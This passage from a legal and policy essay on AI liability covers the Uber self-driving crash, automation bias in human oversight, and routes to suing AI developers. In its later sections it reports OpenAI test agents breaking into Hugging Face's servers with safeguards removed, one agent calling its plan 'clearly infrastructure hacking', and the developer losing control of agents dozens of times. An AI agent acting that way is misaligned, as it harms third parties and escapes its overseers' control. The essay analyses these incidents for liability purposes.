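| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Places her partly in the car's path and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
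| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as Vasquez takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they worried about false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not merely to soften the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

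Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes or so she looked down 23 times. Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip.

The NTSB then worked out what an attentive driver could have done. It began its calculation 3.9 seconds before impact, when the road ahead was straight, because the car was still coming out of a curve when the radar first detected Herzberg and a driver might not have seen her yet. It found that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

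The NTSB also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed to the crash. About five months earlier, the company had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking because the radars in the Volvo and Uber systems could interfere with each other, which Uber's engineers fixed after the crash. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

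Uber could have foreseen that an operator would be distracted. It filmed its operators, and although supervisors seldom reviewed the videos, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It still had no dedicated safety manager, and nobody appears to have checked the videos of Vasquez before the crash.

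### Who faced charges

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County (Jones Day, 2019). The Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a letter of 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons, so the public does not know whether she thought Uber's conduct was not a crime or doubted that anyone could prove it was. She decided this eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report. Polk returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

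Vasquez pleaded not guilty to negligent homicide in September 2020, as reported in DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). A conviction could have meant eight years in prison, according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber’s self-driving car* (2023). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

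LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the prosecutor told the court Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. They also said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, while she was looking at a work messaging program on a second phone on her knee. In 2018 she had told the NTSB that she was using the car's built-in tablet, but the tablet's records contradicted this. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided which phone she was looking at or how much of the blame belonged to Uber.

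Elish expected self-driving cars to create moral crumple zones and discussed this crash as a possible case. I think the label fits only in part. Vasquez had a clear view of a lit road, working brakes and enough time, so people who blamed her were not mistaken. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that seldom fails, and she had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control. Complacency explains why her gaze wandered better than it explains why she started a television programme before the car reached a public road.

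But Uber gave her a task that people are known to do badly, removed the colleague who might have noticed, and rarely checked on her. She was still guilty, but that does not excuse Uber. The criminal process dealt with her conduct without a public examination of the company's. Civil courts can weigh the conduct of both the person and the company, as a Florida jury later did when it divided fault between a distracted driver and Tesla.

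### Whether people can supervise automated decisions

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people cannot reliably provide the oversight such policies require. He added that the policies therefore do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and escape scrutiny by pointing to the human reviewer. The strength of his argument depends on how often reviewers catch mistakes, which has varied widely across experiments.

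Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice greatly improved accuracy, but wrong advice reduced it below the level people achieved without advice.

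*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Members of the American public followed wrong advice from an AI decision aid in 9 per cent of trials, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, more often. The experiment and the mammogram study measured different things, so their rates can't be compared directly. The experiment also tested how people respond to advice, not whether they miss a danger because the system is silent, as Vasquez did.

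Motivation may explain some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check. The radiologists don't fit this explanation well, since they were experts on a familiar task, although no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

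Evidence from real clinics is more limited. In the randomised trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the investigators could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. They took this as evidence that the doctors were not copying its output. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a dangerous suggestion.

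The design of the task also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while annotating data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that earlier studies reached conflicting results on time pressure, perhaps because its effect depends on the task. A reliable system can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, since research cited by the NTSB found that people detect failures less often when failures are rare.

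Green's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it is right about many real arrangements. In the mammogram study, even the best readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong, so an investigator cannot conclude that a doctor was careless just because she followed bad advice.

### A test for a fair charge

Medsker and Virmani say that a person can oversee an AI agent only if she has enough information about the proposed action, enough time to evaluate it, and the authority to refuse it, with the system itself enforcing her refusal. Their list should also include incentives and training. The evidence on crowd workers suggests that people check less when they have nothing to gain or lose by it, and people can't recognise a tool's typical errors if they have never heard of them.

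Suppose a hospital doctor approves 400 AI recommendations during an eight-hour shift, most of them for repeat prescriptions and routine tests. She spends six of those hours seeing patients, which leaves two hours, or an average of 18 seconds for each recommendation. One day she approves a dose that is dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys. The kidney result was on a second screen that takes 30 seconds to open and read.

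| Did she have enough... | Vasquez | The doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Time? | Yes, 2 to 4 seconds to react if she had been watching | No, 18 seconds for a check that takes at least 30 |
| Information? | Yes, a clear view, though the software gave no useful warning | Only on another screen |
| Training? | Yes, three weeks, with practice on pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks | An hour, with nothing about kidney disease |
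| Authority? | Yes, she could brake or steer at any moment | She can reject a dose but cannot shorten the list |
| Incentive? | Mixed: Uber could dismiss her for using a phone but rarely checked | No, managers count approvals and require a written reason for each rejection |

She has two hours, and opening the second screen for all 400 patients would take three hours and twenty minutes. For a rough comparison, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to a language model spent an average of 519 seconds on each case. At that pace, her list would take almost 58 hours. Renewing a prescription needs far less thought than the full diagnostic exercises in that trial, but even two minutes per patient would take more than 13 hours.

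The hospital could make the job feasible by having the tool flag the 40 riskiest recommendations. If she spent 5 seconds on each of the other 360, she would have 135 seconds for each flagged one. This works only if the dangerous errors are among the 40, and the people who choose the flagging rule are responsible for checking that they are.

A missing condition excuses her only if it made a difference to this mistake, so the answers to these five questions should not be added up into a score. If the kidney warning had been in red beside the approval button, the shortage of time would be a weak excuse, because she could have read the warning in two seconds. If the log shows that she approved fifty recommendations in one minute and used the time she saved to look at her phone, she is also to blame for that, even though the list was too long.

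The NTSB asked what an attentive driver would have seen from that seat, on that curve, and how long she would have needed to react. A hospital can do something similar by adding test recommendations with known errors to its doctors' lists. If most of a doctor's colleagues miss the same error she did under the same workload, the investigator should turn to whoever set the workload.

### What the EU asks of developers and deployers

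The AI Act's duties on human oversight, which do not apply yet, cover much of this test. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says the developer of a high-risk system must enable an overseer to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, decide to disregard it, and stop the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, shows that the recent amendments did not change this wording.

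These articles put the burden on organisations, where most of it belongs, rather than on the overseer. A hospital whose overseer exists only on paper could itself be in breach. But neither article mentions workload or incentives. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to do the job, though a regulator or court would have to say so. Awareness of automation bias is rather weak protection for someone who has 18 seconds.

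Another duty in Article 26 could help her. If a deployer has reason to think a system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system. A written complaint that nobody can review the list properly might give the hospital that reason.

### The risk of excusing too much

If operators can always blame a bad design, they may stop paying attention. This concern is serious, and some evidence supports it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that automation bias appears to vary with, and the 2025 survey suggests that people review advice more carefully when they have a reason to. Vasquez's colleagues worked under the same conditions, and those who kept their eyes on the road could fairly object if Uber's failings excused her completely.

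However, blame can only improve what the operator can change. Punishing the doctor for missing the kidney result would not give her more time. She might protect herself by rejecting more recommendations, including good ones, which would harm patients who then don't get the right medicine. People in the West Point study already rejected good recommendations more often than they accepted bad ones.

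It seems better to judge operators by the choices they actually control. Vasquez could have put her phone away. The doctor can read what is on her screen and tell her managers in writing that the list is too long. If she tells them and they don't change it, they bear most of the responsibility for what she misses. If she keeps quiet for a year while clicking through 400 approvals a day, her excuse is weaker, unless she has good reason to fear for her job.

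## Choosing a legal route to liability

A doctor who clicks through 400 approvals a day may deserve some blame for a missed warning, but a patient who wants compensation has to show that someone is legally liable, and that may not be the doctor. Each legal route requires different proof and can be used against different parties. A claimant can usually plead several at once, in case a judge rejects one. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, combines strict product liability, negligence and unfair competition.

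An early procedural win does not settle who is liable, though commentators often write as though it does. A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim has decided only that the claimant's allegations, if true, would add up to a valid claim. A settlement ends the case without a ruling on liability and usually without an admission. Of four cases that come up constantly in discussions of AI liability, only two contain a finding that a company was liable.

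| Case | What happened in court | A finding of liability? |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (British Columbia, 2024) | A tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed | Yes |
| *Mobley v. Workday* (federal court, California) | In 2024 a judge let part of a discrimination claim proceed, and in 2025 she let older applicants join it | No, both rulings were procedural |
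| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (federal court, Florida) | In 2025 a judge refused to dismiss most of the claims, and in January 2026 the parties told her they had agreed to settle | No |
| Google's AI summaries (Munich Regional Court, June 2026) | The court held Google liable for false answers in its search summaries | Yes, by a court whose rulings are open to appeal |

### Negligence

A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her a foreseeable kind of damage. She can sue anyone in the supply chain, from the model's developer to the nurse. Negligence is the route closest to ordinary blame, but courts compare the defendant with a reasonably careful person or firm, so an incompetent firm that did its best can still lose.

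*Moffatt* was a negligence case. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could claim the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket, and linked to a page that contradicted this. The tribunal found that the airline owed him a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and had misled him. It awarded him 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) sees the case as a potential precedent for a corporate duty of care over chatbots. The reasoning is sensible, but the decision came from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings do not bind courts, and Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The case therefore offers little guidance on how carefully a developer must test a language model.

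Claims by strangers are harder, because the claimant has to show that the company owed her a duty. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit by a woman, identified only as Doe, who alleges that ChatGPT worsened the delusions of a man who was stalking her. She says that OpenAI called her report of abuse "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. If she proves this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger. It may still argue that it had no duty to protect her from a user's crimes.

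Negligence law also covers purely financial losses poorly. An American claimant who has suffered no injury or property damage usually needs a special relationship with the defendant to recover them. A business without one may have to bring a different kind of claim. In a case described by National Law Review, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI because a woman had used ChatGPT to represent herself in litigation over disability benefits. Its claims are interference with a contract, abuse of the court process and practising law without a licence.

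### Product liability

In product liability, the claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the maker was careless. In the pharmacy case, the woman who took ibuprofen could argue that the chatbot's design was defective because it answered questions about drug combinations that it should have referred to a pharmacist. She could also argue that its makers failed to warn her. Claimants can sue manufacturers and, in many places, sellers and component makers.

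A court first has to accept that the AI system is a product, which was the main legal issue in *Garcia*. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled that Garcia could treat the app as a product where her claims concerned its design, such as its lack of age checks, not the ideas it expressed. The judge also let Garcia proceed against Google as an alleged maker of a component. The case settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death, and no appeal court considered the judge's distinction.

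The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself, are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*. In February 2026 a San Francisco court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be coordinated. Courts coordinate similar cases to save time, so the order is not a ruling on whether the claimants are right. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats it as a sign that AI claims have grown into large-scale product litigation, which is true of their number.

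Strict product liability is also less strict than its name suggests. To decide whether a design is defective, American courts often ask whether a safer alternative was feasible and worth its cost, much as they would in a negligence case. Strict product liability seldom applies to hospitals, because they mainly supply services. It also fits the Hugging Face break-in poorly, because OpenAI was not selling the main model.

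### Agency and vicarious liability

An employer is vicariously liable when an employee commits a wrong in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised the employee well. Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, so that a company is liable for its software as it would be for its staff. That result seems right, but the doctrine doesn't quite fit, because American agency law has traditionally recognised only persons as agents and regarded software as a tool. Vicarious liability also requires a wrong by the employee, and software has no legal duties to breach.

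Courts can reach the same result by treating the output as the company's own, as the Munich court did when it called the summaries "above all an expression of Google’s business activities". In *Moffatt*, the tribunal likewise held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Schneier attributes to Air Canada the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but those words were the tribunal's summary of what the airline's position amounted to, a position the tribunal called remarkable.

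Agency law is more useful for reaching the company that supplied the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and received only rejections. American discrimination statutes cover employers and their agents. Workday was not the prospective employer, so Mobley argued that it was the employers' agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that it could be if, as he alleged, the employers had delegated to it their traditional task of screening out applicants. She distinguished such screening from supplying a spreadsheet or an email program. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination and his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim.

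The possible agent in the case was Workday, the company, although the case is sometimes described as holding that an AI can be an agent. The ruling depended on the wording of particular statutes, so a patient suing the maker of a triage tool could not simply rely on it. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and neither ruling decided whether it does.

### Consumer protection and public nuisance

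Consumer protection laws forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. A state can sue under them without showing that anyone was injured, and it can use the company's own advertising as evidence. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, damages and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* reports that four of the ten counts rest on the state's consumer protection statute. The others allege negligence, gross negligence, two kinds of product defect, misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida later asked for a temporary order stopping OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

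A private claimant gets less from this route. Nearly every California suit against OpenAI invokes the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant seek an injunction or the return of money the company took from her, but not damages for an injury.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as public health or safety. A government can ask a court to order whoever created the danger to remove it. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld an order making paint companies pay for removing lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply public nuisance law to opioid sales and overturned a judgment of $465 million. A state suing an AI developer for public nuisance therefore has some precedent in California and much less elsewhere.

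### Criminal law

Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, including a guilty state of mind for most serious offences. The main federal hacking law punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Nobody has suggested that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face. One agent described the plan in its reasoning as "clearly infrastructure hacking", but that is not evidence of what an employee intended. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws in such cases (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

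Legislators can lower the requirement to recklessness, meaning the defendant knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. The GUARD Act, a federal bill on chatbots (text on Bill Sponsor), would make it an offence to offer a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard" that it risks drawing minors into sexual conduct. Prosecutors would still have to find out what particular people knew. This is easiest for the individual closest to the harm, which may help explain why the driver in the Uber crash faced charges and the company did not.

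### What defendants say in reply

Companies often argue that they warned the user. Google told the Munich court that people can check its summaries and generally know not to trust AI blindly, but the court rejected both arguments. Air Canada pointed to the correct page, which its chatbot had linked to, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should double-check one part of a website against another. The defence helped OpenAI in Georgia, where the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a judge ruled for OpenAI before trial, partly because the journalist had seen the warnings and soon established that the story was false. The judge also found no evidence that the company had been negligent.

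A warning protects a company best when the person who might be harmed has read it, but it does not help someone who never saw it. Schneier mentions the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who is suing Google in Ontario because its AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. Readers of the summary may all have known that AI makes mistakes, but MacIsaac could not control whether they checked it.

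Companies can also argue, mainly in the United States, that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. Character Technologies argued this in *Garcia*, but Judge Conway said she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech at that stage. The company could still raise the point again with more evidence. Many reports wrongly described this as a ruling that chatbots have no free-speech protection. Even if a higher court disagrees with her, the defense would be weaker against a claim about missing age checks than against one about what the chatbot said.

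Internet companies also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating them as the publisher of information provided by somebody else. For example, it protects a search engine that lists a defamatory web page. Schneier argues that AI summaries are different because the system rewrites the material, as a journalist might. This seems more persuasive for an answer the model composed than for one that mostly quotes a website. A company that uses both defences also risks undermining the second, because insisting that the output is its own speech makes it harder to attribute that output to someone else.

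The remaining defence is that the AI acted on its own, which a California law, AB 316, has barred since 1 January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". They may still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that another party was more at fault. The claimant must also still prove every element of her claim, including the defendant's knowledge where the statute requires it.

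### The suits over the Hugging Face break-in

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by rogue systems. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which lets the owner of a hacked computer claim damages. Hugging Face, the company that was hacked, has not joined the case. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called it "the obvious potential plaintiff" and attributed its inaction to unspecified "structural reasons", according to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

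LASST therefore sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows a claim based on the breach of another law. LASST has to show that it lost money or property itself, and it points to dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a medical association whose staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. But OpenAI can argue that informing people about AI incidents is LASST's ordinary work.

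LASST must also prove that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused the access. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges employees or officers had actual knowledge or were wilfully blind. Staff had several warnings before they resumed the tests, but the public record doesn't show that anyone knew at the time that agents were inside another company's servers. Whether OpenAI had the required knowledge is therefore far from clear, although Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* quotes LASST's claim that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law". AB 316 may not help LASST much either. It applies where AI has allegedly harmed the claimant, and OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed Hugging Face and that LASST chose to respond.

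LASST seeks an injunction rather than damages. The injunction would prohibit unauthorised access, including access by OpenAI's agents, and unfair practices that threaten serious public harm. An order to stop knowingly breaking into computers would largely repeat existing law, although OpenAI would risk contempt of court if it disobeyed. An order that specified how the company must contain its tests would probably achieve more. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

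California's own suit of 16 November avoids several of these problems. The state alleges public nuisance and a breach of the Unfair Competition Law, so it doesn't have to prove that it lost money or that anyone knowingly hacked Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that the company broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls. This may be the easiest claim to prove if the documents support it, because a court can compare what the company promised with what it did without deciding how safe a test should be.

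California wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and make it give up profits from the allegedly risky practices, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The argument that every laboratory has the problem is legally weak, because a court can find a whole industry careless. In a 1932 American case, a court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few tugs then carried them. OpenAI would have a stronger defence if it could show that no laboratory yet knew how to contain such agents, but it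 would then have to explain why it was running them with safeguards removed.

### Liability bills in Congress

Several federal bills would change which of these routes are open. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy unveiled on 1 October 2026, would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). When Hawley announced his plans two days earlier, he described liability for developers who recklessly design agents and users who recklessly deploy them.

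Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so such a bill would help victims less if they could already prove negligence under state law. Its main benefit for civil claims would be to make clear that hacking law covers companies whose agents break in. It could help prosecutors a great deal, because they would no longer have to show that somebody intended the break-in.

A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed draft legislation, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This would help people such as Doe, who never agreed to use the product. An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. Under that bill, Garcia would not have had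 to argue that an app is a product, but she would still have had to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused her son's death.

### Strict liability or negligence for AI agents

Ohm asked Congress to go further and make AI developers strictly liable, so that they would pay for harm however careful they had been. American courts already apply such a rule to people who keep wild animals and to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. A claimant who wanted to extend it to AI agents would generally have to show that the activity is uncommon and carries a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Using an AI office assistant to book flights meets neither condition. A test that sets hundreds of agents to find security flaws with the usual safeguards removed is more likely to qualify, though the damage would probably be financial rather than physical.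 Neither lawsuit over the break-in relies on this doctrine.

The case for strict liability begins with the possibility that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk of AI agents harming third parties. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Hawthorne asks whether negligence would then be an adequate framework. Under negligence law, a developer who took reasonable care would owe nothing, so the injured person would bear the loss.

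Economists have compared negligence and strict liability since Steven Shavell analysed them in 1980. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hacking test without proper containment causes outsiders $100,000 of damage on average. Containment costs $30,000 and reduces the average damage to $20,000. A firm that expects courts to enforce the rules will pay for containment under either one, because it costs less than paying for the uncontained damage. But the firm will run more tests under negligence. If it is careful, it pays only the $30,000 and outsiders bear the other $20,000, so it will run a test worth $40,000 to it even though the full cost is $50,000. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the full cost, so it doesn't run the test.

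Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court would probably not think of. A judge in a negligence case can ask why nobody acted on an alert, but she is unlikely to identify a change in training that would have made the agents less inclined to cheat. An outsider also could not have known in June how much less the agents would attack infrastructure under the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. A firm that must pay for every break-in has a reason to look for such measures itself, which I think is the best argument for strict liability.

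Opponents of strict liability can answer with the same example. Suppose the test, worth $40,000 to the firm, also reveals flaws that other companies can fix, which saves them $15,000. The test is now worth $55,000 to society and costs $50,000, but under strict liability the firm still won't run it because it doesn't receive the extra benefit. Developers might then test dangerous abilities less and know less about their models. This risk is real, but it is smaller if the rule also covers released products, because a firm that skipped its tests would pay for harm from any flaws they would have revealed.

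Supporters of liability may want it to reduce the use of AI in consumer products. Schneier cites tests in which about 10 per cent of Google's AI summaries contained mistakes, and calculates that this amounts to 16,000 wrong summaries a second. He assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true number is lower. He would welcome a rule that made Google invest until such errors were extremely rare, and he accepts that liability could make many current uses of agents commercially unworkable.

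A start-up with $1 million in assets can lose only that much, even if its agent does $50 million of damage, so the threat of full liability does little to deter it. A large developer can absorb a judgment or buy insurance more cheaply, so strict liability might strengthen the biggest companies. But a negligence rule is also expensive for small firms, which need expert witnesses to argue about what reasonable care required.

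Open models are a harder problem because a developer can't monitor or withdraw copies that others have downloaded. If it had to pay for everything strangers did with them, a developer with substantial assets would probably stop publishing, and users who had benefited from the model would lose it. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that would avoid this by sorting AI systems according to how dangerous they are and whether somebody can answer for them. Under the proposal, which borrows from medieval English law on animals, an accountable owner would pay for a system's mistakes, as a dog's owner might, and would face closer regulation if the system was dangerous. The publisher of a low-risk open model would be liable only for malice or extreme carelessness.

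The scheme works least well for its "wolves", dangerous systems that nobody controls. Farrar presents the Hugging Face break-in as an example, but the agents belonged to OpenAI and ran on its computers. Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that California knew whom to sue. He worries instead about an agent without an owner, like the one Leibo and colleagues imagine. No one has yet documented such an agent, but if one caused harm and the victim could not find a defendant, neither negligence nor strict liability would help.

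On balance, strict liability makes most sense for a firm that runs a dangerous agent itself, because the firm can contain the agent, decide how often to run it and keep the records. Negligence suits the publisher of an open model better, because the publisher has little control over the model after release. Many commercial agents fall between these cases, because the developer runs the model on its own servers while a customer chooses the task and supplies the passwords. If such an agent damages a third party's systems, a strict liability rule would have to specify whether the developer, the customer or both must pay.

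## Proving the case, dividing the damages and compensating without fault

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove carelessness, but she must still prove a defect and causation, and the firm she is suing usually has the evidence. If she wins against several firms, one of them may be bankrupt and unable to pay its share. If she cannot prove her case, she gets nothing unless someone has set up another way to compensate her.

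### Why victims struggle with proof

Suppose the man in the triage case sues the adapting firm. He knows what he typed and that the hospital sent him home, but the firm knows where it set the cut-off, whether it ever tested the tool on patients with slow pulses, and which version was running that night. American claimants can demand records of these facts before trial, but courts in much of Europe have traditionally given claimants far less access.

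Even American claimants can have trouble getting evidence. After a Tesla with Autopilot engaged killed a woman in Florida in 2019, the company told the plaintiffs' lawyers that it could not find key data the car had recorded. A hacker working for the lawyers recovered the data from the car's computer, and Tesla then found a copy on its own servers. Tesla denied hiding anything.

Complete records may still not show which setting was at fault, and the tool may answer the same question differently each time. If the patient's expert enters his symptoms a thousand times and the tool puts him in the lowest category 30 times, the court has to decide whether a 3 per cent failure rate for such a patient makes the tool defective. If the firm has since updated the tool, the expert is testing a different version from the one the patient used.

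He also has to show that a correct ranking would have helped him. Suppose, with invented figures, that prompt treatment keeps 60 per cent of such patients out of intensive care. An English or American court would probably accept that it would have helped him, because he only has to show that this is more likely than not. If the figure were 40 per cent, he would probably lose, even though the delay harms many patients like him. Some continental courts require a higher probability than English and American courts do.

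Hilbert proposes that courts presume a defect whenever a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The man would no longer have to find a faulty setting, but the presumption would not help him with the 40 per cent, because it applies only once he has shown that the system caused the harm.

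### What the new EU directive covers

The EU has rewritten its product liability law partly because of these difficulties. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the old rules, but if an update or continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, the directive treats it as newly marketed from that moment.

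Software now counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. But a firm that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, so a firm that downloaded and adapted a free model could not avoid liability by blaming the model.

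Information is not a product, which could be a problem for claimants in chatbot cases. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The pharmacy in the ibuprofen case could argue that its chatbot also only gave bad advice. The woman would reply that her claim is about the software, which should have referred her to a pharmacist. I think she has the better argument, since the software composed the answer for her, but the directive does not settle the point.

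A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable misuse and the effect of any ability the product has to learn after sale. A list of warnings does not make an unsafe product safe. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This would cover an injury caused by Matthias's self-teaching lift, but not a
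 delay alone.

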